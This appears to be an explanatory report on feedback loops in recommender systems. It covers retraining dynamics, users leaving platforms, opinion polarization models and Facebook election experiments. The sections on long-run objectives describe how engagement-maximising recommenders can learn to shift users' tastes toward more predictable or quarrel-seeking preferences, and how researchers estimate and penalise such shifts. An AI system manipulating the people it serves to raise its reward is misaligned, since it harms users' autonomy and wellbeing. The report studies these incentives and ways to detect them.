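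Noordeh and colleagues also assumed that users watch every film the system recommends and rate it exactly as predicted, so the new data always confirms the system's predictions and can never correct its mistakes. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that the outcome depends heavily on whether users follow the recommendations. Suppose a recommender only suggests genres that appear among the last three films a user watched, and the user watches only what it suggests. If their history is action, comedy, action and they watch two more action films, the recommender will never suggest comedy again. Xu and colleagues prove that users who watch only recommendations always end up with a single genre in their history, while users who ignore the recommendations don't, as long as they have some chance of choosing each genre.

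Most people fall somewhere in between. If someone occasionally finds a comedy through a friend, comedy returns to their history and the recommender can suggest it again. Retraining could still narrow their viewing for long periods, but not permanently. The effects should therefore be strongest on platforms where people discover almost everything through the recommender.

### When retraining settles and when it doesn't

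Suppose a recommender predicts how interested people are in a topic, and a higher prediction gives the topic better positions, which leads to more clicks. People's base interest is 1, and better positions add half of the last prediction to the interest that engineers measure:

measured interest = 1 + 0.5 × last prediction

Engineers then use the measured interest as the next prediction. The predictions go 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. At 2, measured interest is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so retraining changes nothing. The prediction is then accurate, but it is twice the base interest. If we replace 0.5 with 1.2, the predictions go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing, although in a real feed limited attention would eventually stop the growth.

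*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such cases. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ, or prediction error, on the data z that the previous model generated:

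θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ(t))

Whether this settles depends on how strongly the model affects the data. D is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance never shifts the data distribution by more than ε times that distance. The size of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if they were piles of earth.

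Two properties of the loss also matter. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, θ_PS, if

ε < γ/β

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states how quickly this happens:

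distance from θ_PS after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × starting distance

In the one-line example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5. The distance from 2 therefore halves every round and is about 0.001 after ten rounds.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Take an app that predicts whether a hiking trail will be crowded (1) or empty (0). Everybody stays away if the prediction is at least 0.5 and comes if it is lower. An app that retrains on the previous day's crowd will predict 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and will be wrong every day. The problem is the sudden jump in people's behaviour at 0.5. Rankings can produce similar jumps, since a tiny increase in a video's score can move it from fourth place to third, where it gets its first viewers.

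Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be optimal. A model is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data the stable model generates. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself generate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and we can adapt their example to a recommender that predicts clicks on football and cookery videos. It predicts a click probability of 0.5 + θ for football and 0.5 − θ for cookery. These predictions affect the videos' positions, so the true click probabilities also depend on θ. They are 0.6 + 0.25θ for football and 0.4 − 0.25θ for cookery.

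| Model | θ | Predicted for football | Actual for football | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model, meaning the one that minimises the loss the engineers chose, overstates users' interest in football. This leads them to click more on football and less on cookery, and such lopsided behaviour is easier to predict. An operator who minimised prediction error across all possible models would therefore have a reason to make users more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

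The two models can't be far apart if the data react only weakly. Under some further assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data. But when the data react strongly, the two models may be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, the one with the highest loss on its own data, when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

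The theory makes two assumptions that fit recommenders badly. It assumes that the same model always generates the same data, whereas a user who has already watched ten football clips may react differently to the eleventh. It also assumes that engineers see the outcome for every case, but they can't see how a user would have reacted to a video the recommender didn't show.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how serious the second problem can be. We can put its example in terms of loans. Suppose 90% of applicants are type A, 10% are type B, and all of them would repay. The bank's model has a single weight, and raising it makes type B look safer and type A look riskier. With complete data, the best weight is zero, which treats both types alike. But if the bank starts with any positive weight, it lends only to type B. It then sees only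 type B repay, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The model ends up as far as possible from the one that complete data would give, even though its predictions never affect whether anyone repays.

### Users who vanish from the data

A recommender can also affect which users it learns from. People who get poor recommendations may leave, and the platform then stops collecting data about them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* calls this a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of voice assistants. If an assistant often misunderstands people with foreign accents, they may stop using it. Its developers then train the next version mostly on data from native speakers, so it may understand people with foreign accents even less.

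De Pasquale and colleagues simulate such a loop with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. In each round, the platform has something to recommend to 40% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2. Everyone else leaves, and new users immediately replace them. Because people tend to join platforms with others like themselves, the chance that a newcomer belongs to Group 1 equals that group's current share of users.

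In the first round, about 297 members of Group 1 and 252 or 253 members of Group 2 leave. Group 1 makes up 49.5% of users, so it gets about 272 of the roughly 550 newcomers and shrinks to 470. If s is its share of users, the average change per round is

s(t+1) = s(t) − 0.1 × s(t) × (1 − s(t))

| Round | Users in Group 1 | Users in Group 2 | Share of all users served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 495 | 505 | 45.1% |
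| 10 | 263 | 737 | 47.4% |
| 20 | 112 | 888 | 48.9% |
| 30 | 43 | 957 | 49.6% |

The share of users with something to watch, shown in the last column, rises steadily only because the people the platform serves worst have left. The platform hasn't improved for anyone, but the rise would please an operator. To notice the problem, the operator would have to compare departures by group or survey people who had left.

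Group 1 collapses because the difference in service drives users away, and their departures also change who joins. If half of all newcomers came from each group regardless of who was already there, Group 1 would settle at about 455 users despite the difference in service.

The example keeps the service rates fixed at 40% and 50%. With retraining, Group 1's rate could fall too, which would speed up the decline. However, real users rarely leave after one bad experience, and many have no equally good alternative. The example shows that a small difference in service can have large effects, but not how often this happens.

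### Random exploration and its cost

The simplest way to learn about videos that the model ranks low is to show some of them anyway. Engineers call this exploration. Noordeh and colleagues cite a theoretical study by researchers at Google DeepMind, which found that random exploration over a large pool of candidates slows the narrowing of recommendations.

Exploration reduces engagement. Suppose people click on 20% of the videos the recommender selects and 5% of random ones. If one in every 20 videos shown is random, clicks per 100 videos shown fall from 20 to 19.25, or by nearly 4%.

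Engineers also learn little about any one video from a modest amount of exploration. To distinguish an appeal of 25% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence, they would need about 550 looks at each video, or 550 million for a catalogue of a million videos. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend exploring where the model is most uncertain, which requires fewer looks. But those cases include users about whom the platform has little data, and several poor suggestions in a row might drive them away. Losing them could strengthen the sampling loop that exploration was supposed to weaken.

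### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Engineers can also correct the log by giving more weight to clicks on items that few people saw. In inverse-propensity weighting, they divide each click by its propensity, the probability that the viewer saw the item.

In the first round of the woodworking example, 30% of viewers looked at the second position. Each click there counts as 1/0.3 = 3.33 clicks, so the woodworking video's 75 clicks become 250. The football clip had a propensity of 0.6, so its 120 clicks become 200. We would expect these numbers of clicks if all 1,000 viewers had looked at both videos, so the woodworking video ranks first. In the second round, the woodworking video's 25 clicks at a propensity of 0.1 again become 250.

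Weighting can't help in the third round, because the propensity is zero and there are no clicks to weight. The method therefore needs some exploration, and it also needs accurate propensities. If engineers wrongly believed that 40% of viewers looked at the second position, they would estimate 188 clicks for the woodworking video and rank it below the football clip. Chaney and colleagues advise operators to record what the recommender did along with how users behaved, so that engineers can later separate the two.

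Small propensities also make estimates noisy. Suppose exploration gives the woodworking video a 1% chance of reaching each of 1,000 viewers, so each click now counts as 100. The video gets 2.5 clicks on average, so its estimate still averages 250, but the standard deviation is about 158, compared with 17 for the football clip. In about 29% of such tests, the video gets at most one click. Its estimate is then 100 or less, which makes it look at most half as good as the football clip.

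More data would help, but halving the standard deviation takes four times as many viewers. Engineers can instead cap the weights. A cap of 20 stops one lucky click from dominating the estimate, but it also lowers the average estimate to 50, and the woodworking video disappears from the feed again.

Chaney and colleagues briefly tried weighting in their simulation with repeated retraining. They found that it could increase users' benefit while reducing homogenization, but they gave no figures and called the work preliminary.

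Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that works without showing anything at random. Engineers specify a range for the probability of a good outcome in each unseen case, then train the model to minimize a pessimistic estimate of its loss within that range. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one, but wide ranges make the bound loose. In a simulation of lending, the method did almost as well as retraining with complete data. A recommender would be a harder test, because most users never see most videos, and engineers may know too little about these unseen cases to set narrow ranges.

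## How recommendations can change the tastes and opinions of users

Exploration and weighting can correct a recommender's estimate of what people like, but they don't help when its recommendations change what people like. To isolate this effect, we can reverse the assumptions of the retraining examples by assuming that the recommender always estimates every user's opinions perfectly and that those opinions change.

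### A small difference that grows

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform that recommends a single type of content, such as political news. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, and each item has a stance r on the same scale. After every item, the opinion moves a fraction α of the way toward that stance:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αr(t)

The recommender shows items with a stance of 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items with a stance of 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 moves to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.595, then to 0.636. The distance to 1 shrinks by a tenth at each step.

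| Steps | User who starts at 0.55 | User who starts at 0.45 | User who starts at 0.55, with 20% random content (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Long run | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The two users began 0.1 apart, and after ten steps they are almost 0.7 apart.

In the last column, the recommender picks an item at random 20% of the time, with every stance from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a user who stays above 0.5, this lowers the resting point only from 1 to 0.9. The random items have an average stance of 0.5, so the average stance the user sees is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. To lower the resting point to 0.75, the operator would have to make half the feed random.

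Random content can also push a user across the threshold, so chance partly determines which side users near the middle end up on. For example, a user at 0.52 who happens to see an item with a stance of 0.1 drops to 0.478, and the recommender then starts showing them items with a stance of 0.

De Pasquale and colleagues simulated 100 such users over 30 steps and found that more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. This trade-off is less general than it looks because they treated engagement as proportional to x × r. Under that formula, a user at 0 who sees items with a stance of 0 produces no engagement. If half the users end up at each extreme, average engagement is 0.5. An operator trying to maximize engagement under this formula would show everyone items with a stance of 1, which would eventually raise the average to 1 and leave no gap between the groups.

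### What if people get bored, or angry?

The model assumes that people move toward what they see and engage with what they agree with. We can reverse either assumption and follow the user who starts at 0.55. "Moving away" means that the opinion shifts away from the item's stance by a tenth of the distance between them, but never beyond 0 or 1.

| | People move toward what they see | People move away from what they see |
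|---|---|---|
| **People engage with what they agree with** | Rises to 0.84 in ten steps | Stays between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| **People engage with what they oppose** | Stays between 0.45 and 0.55 | Reaches 1 in seven steps |

In the top right cell, the user gets tired of items with a stance of 1, and the user's own stance drifts down to 0.505 and then 0.456. The recommender switches to items from the other side, and the user gets tired of those too. In the bottom right cell, people reply to posts that annoy them, so the recommender shows them those posts, and the annoyance drives them further from the other side. The engagement-driven feed therefore polarizes people if both assumptions are true or if both are false.

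Real people probably belong in different cells for different subjects. Someone might tire of football after five clips but grow more attached to a political party with every favourable article. Dean and colleagues' survey of such models includes several in which viewers get bored with what they see or shift away from it.

### Prejudice and the luck of the first clicks

In the simplest model, a user's original opinion matters in the long run only for whether it was above or below 0.5. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, add a prejudice that continually influences the user. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes their work as one of the first attempts to model the whole loop, though for only one user.

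Opinions now run from −1 to +1, and every article takes one of those two positions. In one of the cases that Rossi and colleagues simulate, the rule is

new opinion = 0.15 × prejudice + 0.70 × old opinion + 0.15 × position of the article

The user clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so a user with an opinion of 0.3 clicks on 65% of positive articles and 35% of negative ones. By design, the user's opinion responds to every headline, whether or not they click. Because the user absorbs positive and negative articles equally, confirmation bias can affect their opinion only through the clicks that the recommender learns from.

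The recommender begins by showing one article of each kind. After that, it shows the position with the higher click rate so far 95% of the time and the other position 5% of the time. For a user with a prejudice of 0.3, the formulas give these long-run averages:

| Feed | Opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Both positions equally often | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly positive | 0.60 | 77% |
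| Mostly negative | −0.30 | 63.5% |

A balanced feed makes this user's opinion milder than their prejudice, while a personalised feed makes it either twice as strong as the prejudice or opposite to it. The user has about a 13% chance of clicking on the negative article but not the positive one in the opening pair, which makes the recommender start by favouring the side the user is prejudiced against. Some simulated feeds later corrected such a start, but others didn't. With these weights, either outcome is possible for anyone whose prejudice is between −0.9 and 0.9.

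Random content again reduces the shift in opinion, at a price. Let s be the share of articles the recommender picks at random. For a user with no prejudice and the same weights,

shift in opinion = 0.5 × (1 − s)

extra click rate = 0.25 × (1 − s)²

With 10% random content, the shift in opinion is 0.45 and the user clicks on about 70% of articles, 20 percentage points more than with a fully random feed. Halving the shift requires 55% random content, which cuts the gain in clicks by three quarters, to 5 points.

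Rossi and colleagues conclude that a recommender's success is tied to its effect on opinions. This must be true in their model, because a user with a neutral opinion clicks on half of all articles whatever the recommender does, so the recommender can get more clicks only if the user holds a stronger view. But a real user with mild political views might still have firm preferences about writing style, length or subject, and a recommender could satisfy those without changing the user's politics.

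The model also leaves out other people. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that friends influence opinions too, so a varied feed may have little effect if someone mostly talks to people who agree with them.

### When interests run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask a more general question: if a recommender keeps showing someone the same item or type of item, when does their interest in it grow without limit? They describe interest as a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. The simplest rule they consider is

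μ(t+1) = (1 + k)μ(t) + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. For example, it settles at 2 if k is −0.1 and b is 0.2. A positive k makes interest grow exponentially, and a k below −2 makes it swing more and more widely, just as they do with one video's lead in clicks over another.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two outcomes when a user's interest changes partly by chance. Interest is weakly degenerate if it eventually moves further from its starting point than any given limit, even if it keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate if it eventually stays beyond any such limit. They prove that interest is weakly degenerate if there is some level above which it always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling.

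The condition for weak degeneracy is very mild. If interest rises by 1 when a coin lands heads and falls by 1 when it lands tails, it meets the condition, although nothing in the process reinforces itself. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of a harmful loop. The condition for strong degeneracy is more demanding. The size of each step must be limited, and interest must on average rise by at least a fixed amount per step once it is high enough, and fall by at least a fixed amount once it is low enough.

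Both theorems assume that the user keeps seeing the item forever. Whether interest degenerates then depends on the user's psychology. The recommender determines how fast this happens, because it controls how often the item appears.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in simulations with 100 items, of which the user saw five at a time. For some items, a click raised interest and a skipped recommendation lowered it, while for others it was the reverse. Interests changed most slowly when the recommender picked items at random. They changed faster with two standard algorithms that learned from clicks, faster still with perfect information about current interests, and fastest with perfect information about how each interest would respond to clicks. With every method except random selection, the feed soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest.

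Adding a little noise to the recommender with perfect information about current interests made things worse. The noise occasionally introduced an item that reinforced itself faster than those already in the feed, and that item came to dominate the feed. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process down again. A little exploration can therefore help a recommender find whatever is most habit-forming for a user.

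The paper's most reliable remedy is to limit how often a user sees the same item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. This stopped the runaway growth for the algorithms that explored, but not for those with perfect information. Whether the limit works also depends on what counts as an item. If a user is developing a taste for political quarrels in general, showing them new videos of quarrels doesn't help.

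Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) summarise their paper on a related model in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, on Facebook's research site. In the model, users drift slightly toward recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. The researchers show that even with this slight drift, preferences never settle unless somebody intervenes.

How quickly the feed narrows depends on a parameter β, which controls how strongly the recommender favours high scores. In a common rule, the chance of showing an item is proportional to e^(β × score). If the recommender is choosing between two items with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, it shows the higher-scoring one 55% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 10.

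The researchers also ran an experiment on a large video platform, lowering the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for people who had consistently seen a lot of them. Those people saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%. So showing people less of a type of content doesn't always reduce engagement, even when their past behaviour led the system to recommend it. But the researchers' summary of the experiment doesn't show that anyone's tastes had changed, either before the intervention or because of it. People may have been seeing more of these videos than they ever wanted.

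### Holding preferences steady

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use the geometry of recommender systems to model how tastes change. The inner product of the user's list p and the item's list q again measures how much the user likes the item. After the user sees it, their tastes become

p + η(p · q)q

and the model then rescales this list to length 1. The number η sets how sensitive the user is. If the user likes the item, p · q is positive and their tastes move toward it. If they dislike it, p · q is negative and their tastes move away. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

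Suppose the two numbers stand for romance and drama. A user with tastes (0.6, 0.8) keeps getting purely romantic films, whose list is (1, 0). With η at 0.5, the user's liking for these films rises from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.93 in three steps. After ten steps, a liking that started at only 0.1 would still reach 0.985, and one that started at −0.1 would fall to −0.985.

This makes high ratings easy to achieve. An operator only has to find something the user likes a little and keep showing it. The resulting ratings would be almost no evidence of how well the recommender had matched the user's original tastes.

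If the operator keeps recommending the item that best matches each person's tastes, each person's tastes converge to that item. With a catalogue of ten films, a thousand people with different tastes would end up in at most ten groups. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarization because there may be many groups, spread in all directions, but variety disappears within each group.

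Under the same rule, people can polarize without any personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern build on work by Hązła and colleagues, who proved that a population shown identical, randomly chosen content will almost surely split into two opposing camps. In the simplest model, random content pulled everyone toward 0.5 because people moved a little toward every item. Under this rule, they move away from items they dislike, so a varied feed can drive them apart.

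Dean and Morgenstern then ask how a recommender could leave people's tastes unchanged. It can alternate between items that shift tastes in different directions, whereas always showing the closest match makes tastes drift toward that item. We can picture tastes as angles, with romance at 0° and drama at 90°. If a user is at 45° and the recommender picks at random between a film at 20° and one at 70°, the shifts balance and the user's tastes stay close to 45°. Two films more than 90° apart would not work, because the user would then tend to move away from the middle.

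For longer lists and larger catalogues, the recommender has to choose the probabilities so that the items' combined pull is strongest in the direction of the user's original tastes. Dean and Morgenstern give a method for calculating these probabilities and prove that the total drift grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so the average drift per recommendation shrinks toward zero.

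The proof requires a catalogue with suitable items on all sides of the user's tastes, and it assumes that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If they don't, each film keeps shifting their tastes slightly. The recommender also needs information about the user's initial tastes, but it can only get this by showing items, which changes those tastes. Dean and Morgenstern describe conditions under which it can still infer the initial tastes from the user's reactions.

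### How long-run goals reward changing the user

So far, changes in taste have been a side effect of recommendations. If engineers train a recommender to maximise engagement over a long period, as they can with reinforcement learning, changing users' tastes becomes a way to increase engagement.

Suppose a varied feed gets a click with probability 0.6 in each of ten rounds, for an average total of 6 clicks. A feed made up only of quarrels gets a click with probability 0.4 in each of the first three rounds. By then the user has developed a taste for quarrels, and the probability rises to 0.8 in each of the other seven, for an average total of 1.2 + 5.6 = 6.8 clicks. A myopic recommender, which maximises only the chance of the next click, shows the varied feed. One that maximises total clicks shows the quarrels, because its reward counts only clicks and not the change in the user's tastes.

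*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes are more profitable than others: there may be more content to satisfy them, and strong tastes can produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. Predictable users are also easier to satisfy. If a person always wants the same thing, the recommender rarely shows them something they will skip.

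*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines three terms for this problem. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. A myopic algorithm can hide an incentive that is present. A system may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data, so good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that the incentive is absent. The paper therefore uses extremely simple test environments in which a system will pursue any incentive revealed to it.

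Engineers can reintroduce a hidden incentive without noticing. For example, they might train twenty myopic models with slightly different settings, run each for three months and keep the one with the most engagement. Each model is optimized only for the next click, but the engineers select on three months of results. A model that happens to make its users more predictable therefore has a good chance of being kept.

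### Estimating shifts before deployment

All these models specify in advance how people change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this approach with using data to learn how people change. Carroll and colleagues show how an operator might use data this way before launching a new recommender.

One method trains a neural network to predict each user's next choice from records of what users saw and what they chose. The network first estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula then turns those preferences into choice probabilities. In the formula, an item's chance of being chosen rises exponentially with how well it fits the preferences. Because the network must predict choices by estimating preferences, it learns how preferences change.

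The operator can then simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender produces a list of items, and the simulation draws a choice from that list, adds it to the user's history, and repeats. After many such runs, the operator has a forecast of how the new recommender would change its users' preferences.

To judge the forecast, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences they trust not to be very harmful. These can be either no change at all or "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur if the user received random recommendations. They then ask how much the items a person chose would have appealed to that person under the safe preferences.

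For example, suppose a recommender gives someone a taste for quarrels. The quarrels they choose are worth 0.9 to them now but would have been worth only 0.2 under their initial preferences and 0.3 under their natural ones, for a total of 1.4. A recommender whose selections score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 gets 1.9 and ranks higher, although it produces less engagement. Training on this total instead of on engagement alone penalises a recommender for moving people away from the safe preferences.

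Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who could drift toward tastes that seemed likely to bring them more enjoyment. The researchers made the users more predictable around certain tastes, so that a recommender would gain by moving them toward those tastes. The table shows average totals over 1,000 simulated histories. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

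| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender got the most engagement and moved nearly everyone to the same small region of tastes. Under their initial preferences, the items they chose after this shift would have had no value to them. The myopic recommender, which had a short horizon, moved people in the same direction but less far.

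The penalty reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though many operators would disagree. Operators could also weight the safe preferences differently. The researchers gave all three columns equal weight, but if an operator gave each of the two safe columns less than about a fifth of the weight of engagement, the long-run recommender would score higher without the penalty than with it.

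These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. An operator would have to rely on the neural network's forecasts, which were too optimistic about the worst recommenders. When Carroll and colleagues trained a long-run recommender without a penalty inside the learned simulation, the network's estimate of its sum was 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52, so the estimates put the two in the right order. But for the unpenalised long-run recommender in the table, the network's estimate of the value under natural preferences was 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. An operator who rejected only recommenders with negative forecasts would have launched it.

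The experiment shows that the method can detect an incentive that the researchers planted. It doesn't show that recommenders on real platforms have such an incentive or act on it, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how often that happens. Their simulated users had also interacted with a variety of recommenders, so the network's training data covered a broad range of reactions. A platform that has always ranked by engagement would have little evidence of how its users change under other ranking methods.

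Dean and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of real users. Leqi and colleagues tested the common assumption that a person's enjoyment of each kind of item follows a fixed pattern, and found that it was false. Aridor and colleagues measured how recommendations affect what people believe about the quality of items. Such a change in beliefs can produce the same clicks as a change in taste. Someone who starts watching Korean films after a recommendation may have acquired a new taste, or may have discovered that these films offer what they always liked. Only field experiments can measure how large such effects are on real platforms.

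### Which changes are legitimate?

Even a perfect forecast of how a user's tastes will shift would not show whether the shift is bad. A recommender might lead one person to love chess and another to love videos of people gambling. Their tastes could have moved equally far, and a measure of distance would then give both shifts the same score.

Dean and Morgenstern equate leaving preferences unchanged with not manipulating people. This standard is clear, and it protects users from an operator who wants to change their preferences. But it also rules out most of what people hope to gain from books, music and arguments. Carroll and colleagues, who use initial preferences as one of their two standards, say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep people the same. The starting point is also arbitrary. If a previous recommender gave someone a taste for hostile arguments over three years,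 a new one that holds their preferences steady preserves the damage.

Natural preference shifts are meant to allow for ordinary change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available and fully control how they changed. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they are not neutral. If 80% of a platform's videos are celebrity gossip, 80% of a random feed will be too, and creators may have made those videos because an earlier ranking rewarded them. If people also recoil from what they dislike, as in the model of biased assimilation, random content would polarize them, and the method would count this as safe.

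An operator could instead ask people whether they approve of how they have changed. But a change in someone's values also changes the standard they use to judge it. A person whom a recommender has drawn into a conspiracy theory will probably be grateful, because they now believe the theory. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, but people are bad judges of things they have never experienced. Someone raised in a strict sect might be horrified to learn that they will leave it, yet be glad ten years after leaving. If the operator required approval both before and after a change, the recommender could not help that person leave.

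Each of these tests also requires deciding which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues infer preferences from momentary choices, which they acknowledge may not reflect what people want in the long term. If someone compulsively clicks on quarrels from the first day, a penalty for changing their initial preferences discourages the recommender from weakening the compulsion. On reflection, that person might want the recommender to help them lose interest.

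Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about. We generally accept that a good argument or new information may change someone's mind, but object if the change depends on deception or on exploiting a weakness. This test would distinguish someone who likes chess because they have come to understand it from someone who keeps gambling because the videos they see show only winners. The test is hard to apply to a feed, because every video of a winning gambler might be truthful and only the selection deceptive. There may also be no deceiver, because the engineers only set the system to maximize engagement and it found the selection by trial and error.

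Carroll and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by treating their measures as a warning. A large departure from the safe shifts is a reason to investigate, and they accept that this will sometimes flag harmless changes. Someone still has to investigate and decide whether a change is harmful. The operator could leave that decision to users by telling them which way a feed tends to move people like them. But a person who has never cared about chess has little basis for deciding whether to start.

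## What experiments on existing feeds found about filter bubbles and polarization

Every model of changing tastes makes assumptions about how people react to what they see. Researchers can test some of those assumptions by turning a platform's ranking on or off, or changing part of it, for randomly chosen users and comparing them with users whose feeds stay the same.

In an early non-political experiment, Holtz and colleagues (*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, 2020) gave one group of Spotify users podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to. A control group got podcasts that were popular with people of a similar background. Personalisation raised podcast streams by about 29%. It made individual users' listening about 12% less diverse, but listening across the whole group became about 6% more diverse.

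These last two results can both be true. Suppose three listeners each play popular podcasts about news, comedy and sport. After personalisation, one listens to history and cooking, another to chess and gardening, and the third to physics and film. Each person has gone from three subjects to two, while the group has gone from three to six. An operator who looked only at engagement, or only at the variety of podcasts played overall, would see an improvement and miss that each person's listening had narrowed. The increase in overall variety also depends on the baseline, since recommending popular podcasts pushes everybody toward the same few titles and almost any personalisation would spread listeners across more of them.

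### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let academics run experiments on consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but he also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

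In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The table combines figures from Iyer and the project's announcement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The last three chronological figures are calculated from the announcement's percentage changes.

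| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| From politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The first two rows allow a rough test for a filter bubble. Facebook's ranking added 5.6 percentage points of like-minded content but also 2 points from the other side, displacing content from sources in the middle. Most of the like-minded content was there without the ranking because people had chosen like-minded friends, pages and groups, so this looks more like an echo chamber than a filter bubble, as defined earlier.

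Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time per day on the platforms than those with the ranked feed (37% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more). But three months of the chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, polarization on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a more targeted change over the same three months. It moved everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for a random half of 23,377 users. Like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these people saw, or from 143 posts a day to 92. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from sources in the middle.

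The researchers measured eight main attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on all eight. People also partly compensated for the change by reacting to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller proportion of posts from the other side.

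Facebook feeds contain little politics, which may partly explain the null result. Political content made up about 7% of what the median user saw and 13.5% of what participants in the chronological experiment saw. If like-minded posts were political about as often as the rest, only four to seven of the 51 removed each day were political. Nyhan and colleagues included non-political posts because these can also signal which side someone is on, but such signals are presumably weaker than an argument about the election.

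A third experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. Polarization again did not change significantly, but participants knew less about the news, since reshares had also brought them reliable reporting.

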